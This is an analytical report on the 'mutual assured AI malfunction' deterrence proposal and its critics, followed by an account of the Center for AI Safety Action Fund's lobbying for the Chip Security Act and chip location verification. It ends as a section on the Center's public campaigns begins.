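Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, listed seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They concluded that MAIM clearly lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Both sides know that a nuclear attack would be unmistakable, visible on its way and easy to trace, and that the victim's own missiles would very likely survive it and get through. Under MAIM, a state might not notice a rival's dangerous AI project or know who had attacked its own project. The attack might also fail. The victim could rebuild the data centre, train its model somewhere else or spread the work over many sites.

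Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this was the wrong test, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A saboteur therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the victim needn't know who did the damage, because the project is ruined either way. They are right on both points, but their answer is hard to reconcile with what they say about red lines. Mild sabotage can warn a rival that it has gone too far only if the rival realises that someone sabotaged it and has some idea who and why.

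It is less clear that sabotage would do lasting damage. Abecassis noted that Stuxnet, the worm that Hendrycks and his co-authors cite as a precedent, probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Developers watch a training run closely and can return to the last good copy if something goes wrong. Abecassis had also taken part in war games about superintelligence in which the American and Chinese players routinely sabotaged each other. They slowed each other down, but he had seen no game in which spying, hacking or even missiles stopped AI development. He called this a limited sample, and the results of a war game depend heavily on what its designers assume.

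Hendrycks and Khoja repeated the paper's point that large data centres are hard to protect, and added that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

A delay of months might be enough if the rivals are close. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so sabotage that delayed American developers by six months would have erased their lead. A country far behind gains much less from a delay. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves wrote that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

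Any delay would also be temporary. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out in *Against racing to AGI* that algorithms and chips would keep improving while sabotage held back the largest projects, until developers no longer needed huge data centres to pass today's frontier. Hendrycks and Khoja could accept this, since they want MAIM only to buy time.

Wildeford and Delaney's best objection is that China's leaders might rather risk American superintelligence than nuclear war. The United States declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja did not answer this objection directly, and their own example strengthens it. If fear of nuclear retaliation has protected the American power grid from China, it could also protect American data centres.

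Defenders of mutual assured AI malfunction could reply that leaders take greater risks when they think their country's survival is at stake. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, but they don't rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a similar gamble would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

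How much leaders would risk depends partly on whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argued that a nuclear power could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Delaney also thought that dozens of warheads would probably survive. If Beijing shares this view, it has less reason to start a dangerous fight over a data centre. MAIM depends on leaders fearing the loss of their deterrent, whether or not that fear is justified.

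### Self-defence or provocation?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at RAND, an American think tank that has long worked on nuclear strategy, were among the first to criticise the plan. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that this mistook self-defence for aggression, since it is the state reaching for total dominance that coerces others. They admitted that few people yet see building superintelligence as a hostile act, but expected this to change, and wrote that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

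If a project is a bid for world domination, sabotage looks like self-defence. But the saboteur has to judge this alone, with incomplete information, and the people running the project may believe they are building a better research tool. Whether an attack is defensive therefore depends on states' ability to see each other's work, which Arnold had questioned.

Hendrycks and Khoja also compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That example shows that a state will sometimes attack a programme before it succeeds, but not that it would do so if the other country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

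Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, returned to the subject in early 2026, after the reply. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to destroying a whole AI industry, but a weaker one if a saboteur needs to disable only the few sites that run a recursion and can identify them.

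His deeper objection was that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. In his view, peace held because both sides knew that neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. A president who sees a doubtful radar signal can wait, because American submarines will still be able to retaliate an hour later, but a leader who suspects that a rival is weeks away from superintelligence may lose everything by waiting. Mazarr and his colleagues had warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

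Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is preemptive, but blame the danger on superintelligence itself. They say leaders will be tempted to strike first anyway, so governments should set up rules and warning steps now. This is their best argument for MAIM as policy advice. It would be stronger if they could show that announcing a policy of sabotage on balance reduces the temptation to strike first.

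### If stopping costs as much as being sabotaged

The RAND critics also doubted that the threat of a MAIM attack would persuade a state to halt its own AI programme. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, halting "would entail essentially the same costs" as being attacked, because the state loses the programme either way.

An invented example makes the point easier to judge. Suppose a state values superintelligence at *V* = 100 in arbitrary units, and building it costs *c* = 10. The chance that rivals successfully sabotage the project is *s* = 0.8. *L* is any further loss that comes with the sabotage, such as damage to the power grid, sanctions or war. Staying out of the race is worth 0. Racing is worth

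(1 − *s*)*V* − *c* − *sL*

and the state races if the result is above zero. The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Case | *V* | *c* | *s* | *L* | Value of racing | Does it race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage costs only the project | 100 | 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Sabotage brings a further loss | 100 | 10 | 0.8 | 20 | −6 | No |
| Sabotage almost always works | 100 | 10 | 0.95 | 0 | −5 | No |
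| The prize is ten times larger | 1,000 | 10 | 0.8 | 20 | 174 | Yes |
| The state fortifies its project | 100 | 25 | 0.6 | 20 | 3 | Yes |
| Leaders fear losing control | 40 | 10 | 0.8 | 0 | −2 | No |

In the first case, the state expects sabotage to ruin four projects in five, but it still races because it loses only the 10 it spent if it fails, while success brings 100. Rivals relying on sabotage alone would have to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time to stop it. If failure also brought a further loss of 20, the state would hold back, and any further loss above 12.5 would be enough to deter it.

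Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, where an action will probably fail, from deterrence by punishment, where it will leave the actor worse off. In the example, *s* measures denial and *L* measures punishment. Abecassis reached the same conclusion without the arithmetic, arguing that because sabotage probably only delays a project, MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to end in war.

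A similar calculation shows why nuclear deterrence is so much stronger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike. In the example's terms, it is (*c* + *sL*)/(1 − *s*), which comes to 50 when *L* is 0 and 130 when *L* is 20. The state in the example values its prize at 100, so it races when *L* is 0 but not when *L* is 20. In a nuclear standoff, *L* is the destruction of one's own country, so almost no prize is large enough. On that model's assumptions, the winner of a race to superintelligence would face no such retaliation because it would dominate everyone else. Under MAIM, rivals would act before anyone wins, but losing a data centre is a far smaller loss than losing a country.

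The size of the prize is another problem for deterrence. Leaders who agree with Hendrycks and Khoja that superintelligence could bring total dominance will be more willing to sabotage other countries' projects, but they will also want superintelligence more themselves. When *V* rises to 1,000, an extra loss of 20 is no longer enough to stop the state, and it would take a loss of almost 240 to do so.

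Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM can be useful even if a state keeps racing. Rivals would aim their threats at especially dangerous methods, above all the recursion, pushing the state towards safer ones. The state would also have to spend money protecting its projects, leaving less for research. And if it ignored every warning, other governments would know its intentions and could consider stronger measures.

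The argument about safer methods is the best of these, and it answers much of the RAND objection. The objection assumes that obeying means giving up AI development altogether, but Hendrycks and Khoja ask states to give up only the methods that threaten everyone else. Suppose a slower method offers a prize of only 40, but rivals tolerate it, so the chance of sabotage is 0.1. At the same cost, it is worth 26, compared with 10 for racing in the first case. The state is better off with the slower method, without anyone having to threaten war. This works only if rivals can tell the two methods apart.

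The argument about expense is weaker. In the table, fortification costs the state an extra 15 but cuts the chance of sabotage from 0.8 to 0.6, which is enough to make racing worthwhile again. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, but a state that has decided to race has little reason to sign.

The "stronger measures" would raise *L* and so might well deter the state, but they are also the escalation that the RAND critics feared. Only a severe threat could stop a determined state from pursuing a large prize, and such a threat could also start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that, in practice, they did not believe a state would race at all costs against such opposition. They may be right, but that is a judgement about how leaders behave and doesn't follow from the theory.

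Fear of an accident could provide some of the deterrence instead. In the table's last row, leaders see a 30 per cent chance of losing control of a finished superintelligence and count that as a loss of 100. A finished project is then worth only 40 to them, so they stay out even without a threat of punishment.

The example also sets the value of staying out at zero. This is a large assumption, because a state's choice depends as much on what it expects from staying out as on what it expects from racing. If the leaders believe that their rival will race and win, staying out might be worth −30, and racing at −6 would be the better choice. If they expect a share of the benefits from a rival's project or a joint one, staying out might be worth 15, which is better than racing at 10.

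Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base their own case on a model in which two states get 5 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each state then does best by holding back, as long as it trusts the other to do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two states that choose whether to race or pause, and concludes that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. Such results depend on the payoffs assumed. In the first model, if the lone racer got 6 instead of 3, both states would race.

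Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum were undecided whether deterrence would help. Deterrence could give researchers time to make AI safer and diplomats time to reach an agreement. But states might train their AIs to outdo a hostile power, which could make the AIs more inclined to seek power for themselves, and too much hostility could make agreement impossible.

### Sudden or gradual?

After the reply, Delaney estimated how likely the prediction was to come true. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 per cent chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 per cent. If each estimate were ten points higher, the result would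 be 39 per cent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15 per cent. Hendrycks and his co-authors called MAIM a "default" in 2025, but even 39 per cent is well below what one would expect of a default. Still, a one-in-four chance of such a confrontation would be reason enough for governments to plan for it.

The RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up with the frontier and prepare their societies for AI-assisted attacks and accidents. Karl Mueller, another of the three original critics, wrote *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) with Frelinger. Their strategy also aims to make the American AI industry more resilient, and does not try to win the race or slow it down.

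These plans contradict MAIM on whether countries should protect their AI infrastructure. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and fortify its infrastructure so that nobody can gain by attacking it, but Hendrycks and Khoja want both countries to leave theirs exposed, because a fortified project looks like a bid for dominance.

Who is right depends largely on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects a long series of small advances that come sooner in some fields than in others, so that no country ever gets a sudden chance to dominate. If so, a state has little to fear from a rival's fortified data centre, and leaving its own exposed only invites attack. If instead a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, fortification is alarming, and a promise not to attack would be hard to keep. The record so far supports Mazarr, because American and Chinese AI have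 stayed close together, but it can't settle the matter, since a fully automated recursion would be new.

### Have governments taken it up?

A government that adopted MAIM in full would say which AI projects it was prepared to sabotage, and would leave its own data centres open to sabotage too. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing "seems to be thinking this way". He said American officials assumed that the United States was ahead and could stay ahead.

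The US government's public statements support him. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Rendall and colleagues quote the president as saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote their paper partly to argue against that attitude. Governments can still prepare for sabotage in secret, and Hendrycks and Khoja think this is normal work for intelligence agencies and military hackers. But secret plans would deter rivals only if they suspected the plans existed.

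Western accounts of Chinese thinking suggest the same. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition rather than a sudden strategic defeat, and think that spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that more influential figures in China than in America doubt that today's language models can develop into superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing".

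A Chinese government that doesn't expect superintelligence has no reason to threaten American data centres. That makes conflict less likely, but it also weakens the case for MAIM, because American developers then face no threat to deter them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM works only if the main players already believe in it. Abecassis asked why, apart from controls on chip exports, states were not yet visibly threatening or sabotaging each other's AI. Supporters can fairly answer that nobody has yet started a full recursion, but that means the theory has not had a real test.

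In *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, published in the Washington Examiner, the economist Sebastien Laye urged policymakers to take MAIM seriously as a basis for future agreements, but called its Cold War nuclear analogy antiquated and speculative. Wildeford and Delaney also foresaw a political obstacle. If an American president slowed AI development because China had threatened to sabotage it, opponents could accuse the president of giving in to blackmail.

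## What has the Action Fund asked of Washington, and with what result?

The Action Fund wants the United States to track its advanced AI chips after they leave the country. This is one item on its federal agenda, but every post it has published since September 2025 has been about the Chip Security Act, a bill meant to do this. By early December 2026 the bill had strong support in both parties and a fair chance of passing as part of the annual defence act, but Congress had not yet passed it. There is little evidence that the Action Fund was the reason for the bill's progress.

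### A small lobby in a crowded city

Organisations that lobby Congress must report every quarter what they spent and which bills they worked on, but, as in Sacramento, they needn't say how much they spent on each bill. FDD Action (2026), which lobbies on foreign policy and security, reported $300,000 for the last quarter of 2025. It listed more than thirty bills under banking alone, including the Chip Security Act and sanctions on Russia and Iran. Such a report shows that a group lobbied on a bill, but not how much effort it put into that bill.

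The Action Fund is small by Washington's standards. It paid outside lobbyists roughly $500,000 in 2024, a figure that includes work in California. Much of the money may well have been spent there, since the Fund's description of its work that year, in Siviq's copy of its tax return, mentions California's SB 1047 but no federal bill.

Even the whole sum would be about 0.5 per cent of the nearly $92 million that lobbying firms earned from AI-related issues in the first nine months of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. The $92 million excludes what Meta, Microsoft and Google spend on their own in-house lobbyists. The consumer group Public Citizen, in *Generative Influence*, counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, and found that the vast majority represented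 companies.

These totals overstate the opposition to the Action Fund, because they cover everything from data centres to self-driving cars. But they show how many other people were competing for the same congressional staff's attention.

Spending on elections is larger still. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in 2025 that technology interests had launched a $100 million "pro-AI" super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates (*AI Safety Newsletter #62*). The Action Fund spent about a fortieth of that on all its work in 2024.

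### From diplomacy to deterrence

*Action Fund Policy Priorities* probably contains the Action Fund's earliest federal agenda. The page is undated, but the Action Fund probably wrote the list in 2024 or early 2025. It calls on the United States to lead in convening the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments created in 2024, and it uses the name "AI Safety Institute" for the American member, which the Commerce Department renamed in June 2025.

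The Action Fund endorsed "Superintelligence Strategy" almost as soon as it came out. In the *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper* of 6 March 2025, Krovi called it "a call to action" and the "most implementable approach yet" to national security in the age of AI. Twelve days later, in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*, the Action Fund summarised its advice on the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration was preparing. It organised the advice under the three pillars of "Superintelligence Strategy", which are deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

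| Subject | Priorities page (probably 2024 or early 2025) | Summary of the Action Plan submission (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Federal money and quicker permits | Faster domestic production |
| Immigration | Reform to keep skilled workers | Simpler routes for top AI talent |
| Exported chips | A registry, and geofencing built into the hardware | Mandatory location verification, with a licensing and notification system |
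| Developers of advanced AI | Safeguards, protection for whistleblowers, reports on who their customers are | Stronger reporting requirements |
| AI Safety Institute | Lead the international network | Perhaps focus on enforcing export controls |
| Other countries | Common standards, and cooperation on the chip supply chain | More spying on foreign frontier AI, and cyberattack capabilities to deter rivals |
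| Drones and robots | Not mentioned | Secure supply chains |

The two lists agree about chips and skilled workers, but the second is much more hawkish. The clearest change is in the proposed role of the AI Safety Institute, which goes from bringing governments together to possibly helping catch smugglers. The institute's scientists test AI models, so they are not an obvious choice for that work. The Action Fund may have been looking for a role that a new administration with little interest in "safety" would fund, although it didn't give that reason.

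The summary of the submission also covers only part of what the paper says about deterrence. It recommends the spying and cyberattack capabilities that a threat of sabotage would need, but leaves out the measures meant to stop such a threat from starting a war, such as inspections, data centres far from cities and an agreement not to fortify them. Some of these measures need China's consent, but the United States could begin moving its own data centres without it. If the administration had adopted only the summary's recommendations, it would have prepared for sabotage without making a standoff any safer.

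On 29 April 2025 the Action Fund announced that it was joining the ASAP Coalition. "ASAP" probably refers to the American Science Acceleration Project, a plan by two senators to speed up American research. The Action Fund's next three posts, in September, December and the following March, were all about the Chip Security Act.

### What the Chip Security Act would do

Members of both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, so smugglers buy them through companies in other countries and ship them to China. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a way to check that exported chips have not been diverted.

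The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for sales such as an American company's sale of 10,000 advanced chips to a data centre in Malaysia. The mechanism could be software that shows roughly where the chips are, periodic visits by auditors, or a certificate from an American-owned company that still controls the chips. A seller that obtained credible information that the chips had been diverted would have to tell the department. The bill would also order a study of further safeguards.

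The Action Fund's posts make the bill sound stricter than this. *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Endorses the Chip Security Act* (2026) said the bill would close the smuggling gap "by requiring location verification". An audit does verify location in a loose sense, but the Action Fund used the phrase for a proven technology that could "deploy at scale", not for manual audits. Its earlier explainer, *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* (2025), more accurately said that the bill "does not mandate a specific technology".

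The committee's version has other weaknesses. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, this version lets companies count some of their existing security practices as chip security mechanisms. It also lets the commerce secretary, after consulting other departments, waive some rules if they would harm American competitiveness. A secretary who disliked the law could use that power to weaken it.

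The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complained that "periodic" audits don't have to be surprise audits, so a smuggler could move the evidence before the auditors arrived. She also noted that the original bill had set shorter deadlines, and blamed the chip industry for the change. Rehman says she has no legal training and can only guess about the industry's role. Her point about audits is still right, because a data centre owner who knows when inspectors are coming can usually control what they find, for example by borrowing chips for a day.

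### How much smuggling?

The Action Fund estimates that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024, worth $5–7 billion. That is $36,000 to $50,000 a chip, a plausible price for Nvidia's best products. All three of the organisation's posts on the bill give the estimate without a margin of error. Smuggled sales aren't publicly reported, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

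Other evidence besides this estimate suggests that smuggling happens on a large scale. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. One of them was a co-founder of Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors had brought a similar case in November 2025 over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. The charges alone don't prove smuggling, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, has also called it "just a fact" and said his bureau may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg".

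The same issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter relayed a Reuters report that American investigators had already hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips to find out which ones ended up in China. A hidden tracker can expose a particular smuggling route, but investigators have to suspect the shipment first.

The Action Fund is less careful about what the smuggled chips do. In its endorsement, it said the chips diverted in 2024 powered "everything from PLA missile simulations to Uyghur surveillance systems" (the PLA is China's army). But the missile case in its own explainer concerns an American company that paid $140 million over its chip software. The case is a good reason to enforce export controls, but it did not involve smuggled AI chips, and location verification would not have prevented it.

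### Timing a chip's reply

The Action Fund prefers "ping-based" location verification, in which a server times a chip's reply to a message. Over optical fibre, each millisecond of the round trip adds 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. Cables rarely run straight and equipment adds delays, so the chip is usually much closer than that maximum.

A chip might be licensed for use only in Singapore and required to answer a server there within 5 milliseconds. To do that over fibre, it must be within about 500 kilometres of the server. If a smuggler takes it to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip through fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds. Even a radio link at the full speed of light would need 17, so the smuggler can't pass the test by paying for a faster connection.

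One server can only place the chip within a circle around that server, but several can narrow its location to the area where their circles overlap. If a server in Singapore gets the chip's reply in 3 milliseconds and one in Kuala Lumpur gets it in 1, the chip is within 300 kilometres of Singapore and 100 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur.

In its December 2025 fact sheet, *The Chip Security Act*, the Action Fund claims that this method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres. A single server could guarantee that accuracy only if the chip's answer came back within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time taken to compute it. The method would therefore need servers close to the data centres, or enough servers that their circles overlap only in a small area. Telling Singapore from Shenzhen doesn't require such precision, but it matters more in a place like Hanoi, which is less than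 150 kilometres from the Chinese border.

Errors in this test mainly affect honest customers, because congestion can make a chip look further away than it is but never nearer. If the system checked a million chips a year and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, someone would have to investigate 1,000 false alarms. The Action Fund itself says the Commerce Department's export-control bureau already lacks the resources to stop smuggling. Repeating a failed test a few times would remove many of these alarms, because congestion is temporary.

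A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. The seller would then know that the chip had stopped responding, but not where it was. That is still useful, because if 2,000 of a customer's chips stopped responding at once, the seller would have reason to ask the customer why.

The test can't show who uses a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet, and the test will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule about this loophole in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

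### The industry's objections

Nvidia's slogan against the bill was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and Nvidia worried that hackers might find any it built. The Action Fund answered that location software would operate openly, under the control of the chip's owner and without access to the owner's data. It added that operators already collect information on each chip's temperature and power use, which can reveal more about a customer's business than the chip's rough location does.

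This addresses privacy well, but if owners control the software, those who are smugglers can switch it off. The system then works only if someone treats silence as suspicious and follows up.

The fact sheet also compares the proposal with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The Action Fund is right that the comparison is unfair, because proving a chip's location doesn't let anyone read the data on it.

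The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body that includes Nvidia, said in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the opposite (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". He wants the bill to pass, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when asked.

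There is better evidence than Foster's memory that location verification is feasible. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that location software was "technically feasible to develop". It also says that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips, which suggests that they can do so.

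The industry's narrower complaint, that no one has tried this worldwide, is still fair. Trade associations wanted proof "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Action Fund called this a Catch-22, because nobody can prove that a system works everywhere without deploying it everywhere. Both sides have a point, and the obvious compromise is to start in a few countries where smuggling is common. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year, which would leave some time for a trial.

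The trade associations also pointed out that many data centres are "air-gapped", or cut off from outside networks for security, so their chips couldn't answer a ping. The bill's audits and certificates would work for these sites, but they are also the options most open to cheating, so allowing them too freely would weaken the bill elsewhere.

Another objection is that American chipmakers would lose customers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalled voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and he expects the same to happen with chips. The Action Fund argues that verifying where chips go would let the government approve more exports to countries it trusts. Without verification, it says, the government has to block sales to whole regions or put up with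 smuggling.

The satellite story is a better argument against the other two bills the former congressman attacks, which would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking machines. A buyer in Malaysia with nothing to hide loses little by proving where its chips are. Still, some governments will dislike American software reporting from their data centres, and verification will increase exports only if officials then choose to approve more of them.

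The Action Fund was also too confident that Chinese buyers had no other source of chips. In September 2025 it wrote that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce only 200,000 a year. According to Townhall, Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in China in the first half of 2025 and 572,000 in the first half of 2026. These numbers come from an opponent of the bill, and they don't measure how good the chips are or when Huawei made them. But they suggest that Chinese buyers could get more chips than the Action Fund's figure implied.

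### Should a smuggled chip stop working?

On its priorities page, the Action Fund supports "hardware-level geofencing", so that chips "become unusable" in unauthorised countries. But in its December 2025 fact sheet, it praises the Chip Security Act for a clause saying the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's performance, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also repeats Nvidia's slogan against backdoors, kill switches and spyware, and says it agrees.

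The Action Fund defended the bill by pointing to a clause that excludes geofencing, one of the group's own listed priorities, as well as kill switches. A clause that excluded only kill switches could have been consistent with that priority. The Action Fund defines a kill switch as a way to turn off a chip remotely, whereas a geofenced chip might check its own location and stop by itself, with nobody outside able to trigger it.

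The dates suggest that the Action Fund changed its mind, or at least its tactics. The priorities page is probably the older document. By March 2025 the Action Fund was asking the administration for location verification, and its summary of that request didn't mention geofencing. An organisation can reasonably back a bill that gives it half of what it wants, but the Action Fund has not publicly explained the change, and the old priority was still on its website after the fact sheet appeared. Perhaps nobody updated the page, or perhaps the Action Fund still wants geofencing and thought the bill would fail if it said so.

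A chip with only location software would keep training models in China after its seller had reported it missing. The bill therefore relies on deterring middlemen, who may lose their supply or go to prison, but it spares honest buyers the risk of a faulty geofence.

In the fact sheet, the Action Fund also overstates what the clause does, saying the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. As quoted, the clause only establishes that the bill doesn't *require* mechanisms that hinder a chip. It would not stop a company from adding a kill switch voluntarily, and the quoted words don't mention backdoors or spyware.

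### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in late March 2026, soon after the Super Micro charges. The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill that Congress almost always passes.

Reports from November differ on how far the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills had advanced. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) stated that the Senate's version of the NDAA already contained them, but two days later Newsroom America described them as still under consideration. Even if the Senate's version did contain them, negotiators from the two chambers can drop them from the final text. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), negotiators removed a different chip provision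 from the previous year's act after Nvidia opposed it, even though it had supporters in both parties.

The bill's prospects improved sharply that autumn, largely for reasons other than lobbying by nonprofits. The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China called the espionage claims unfounded. Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied its members. Lau and colleagues write that the episode added momentum to the chip bills, and that the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported putting chip restrictions in the final act.

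On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, backed a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The White House had given legislators technical advice on some of the bills but had not endorsed them as of November.

### What changed, and who gets the credit

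The Action Fund's clearest success came in July 2025, when the administration's AI Action Plan included an instruction to officials to explore location verification for AI chips. The organisation had asked for this four months earlier, though it wanted verification to be mandatory. The timing is consistent with the Action Fund having influenced the plan, but the administration was hearing from many others, and members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in the meantime. Nobody in the administration has publicly credited the Action Fund with the idea.

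Policy on the larger question of selling chips to China moved against the Action Fund. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, more than six times the number the Action Fund thinks smugglers moved in 2024. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. But catching smugglers achieves much less if the government is willing to license the same kinds of chips for sale.

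The Action Fund had tried to present its bill as something the administration already wanted. It quoted David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. But the following month Sacks opposed another bill, which would tighten the rules on legal sales by requiring licences for chip exports. The same House committee approved that bill by 42 to 2.

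Enforcement has become somewhat tougher, as the Action Fund wanted. The Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines resulting from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. In November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies. The results of the Action Fund's requests for more spying and better cyberattack capabilities are harder to trace, because governments keep such work secret.

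Nearly all of this would probably have happened without the Action Fund. Other groups lobbied for years on China and on AI, and several worked on the same bill. FDD Action reported lobbying on it, as did the American Security Fund, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety and biosecurity. The American Security Fund's lobbying firm earned $30,000 from the group in the third quarter of 2025 (Allegiance Strategies, 2025). The House committee on China promoted the bill through its own report on DeepSeek, which it accused of using restricted Nvidia chips. The Action Fund published its explainer four months after the bill was introduced and formally endorsed the bill ten months after. The endorsement thanked five House members for their leadership, including the China committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, whose first name it wrongly gave as Brian.

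Most lobbying happens in private meetings, so published posts are a poor measure of it. A short fact sheet can be very useful to a congressional aide who has an hour to understand signal delays, and the Action Fund may have won over a few offices this way. But there is no public evidence that it was as close to the drafting of the Chip Security Act as it was to that of SB 1047.

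## How does the Center campaign in public, and how does that fit its own strategy paper?

The Action Fund works mostly in congressional offices, while the Center also campaigns among the public. In May 2023 the Center published a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction, without proposing any policy. In October 2026 it backed Team Human, a petition led by YouTube creators that calls for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. "Superintelligence Strategy," which Hendrycks co-wrote, had rejected a voluntary moratorium as unenforceable. The evidence suggests that the Center still believes in deterrence and sees a verified agreement as compatible with it, so backing the petition may be less of a reversal than it looks. But Team Human leaves out the threat of force, which is essential to the paper's strategy.

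### One sentence about extinction

The 22-word statement of 30 May 2023 says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center gathered signatures before publishing it and listed the names on its website. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

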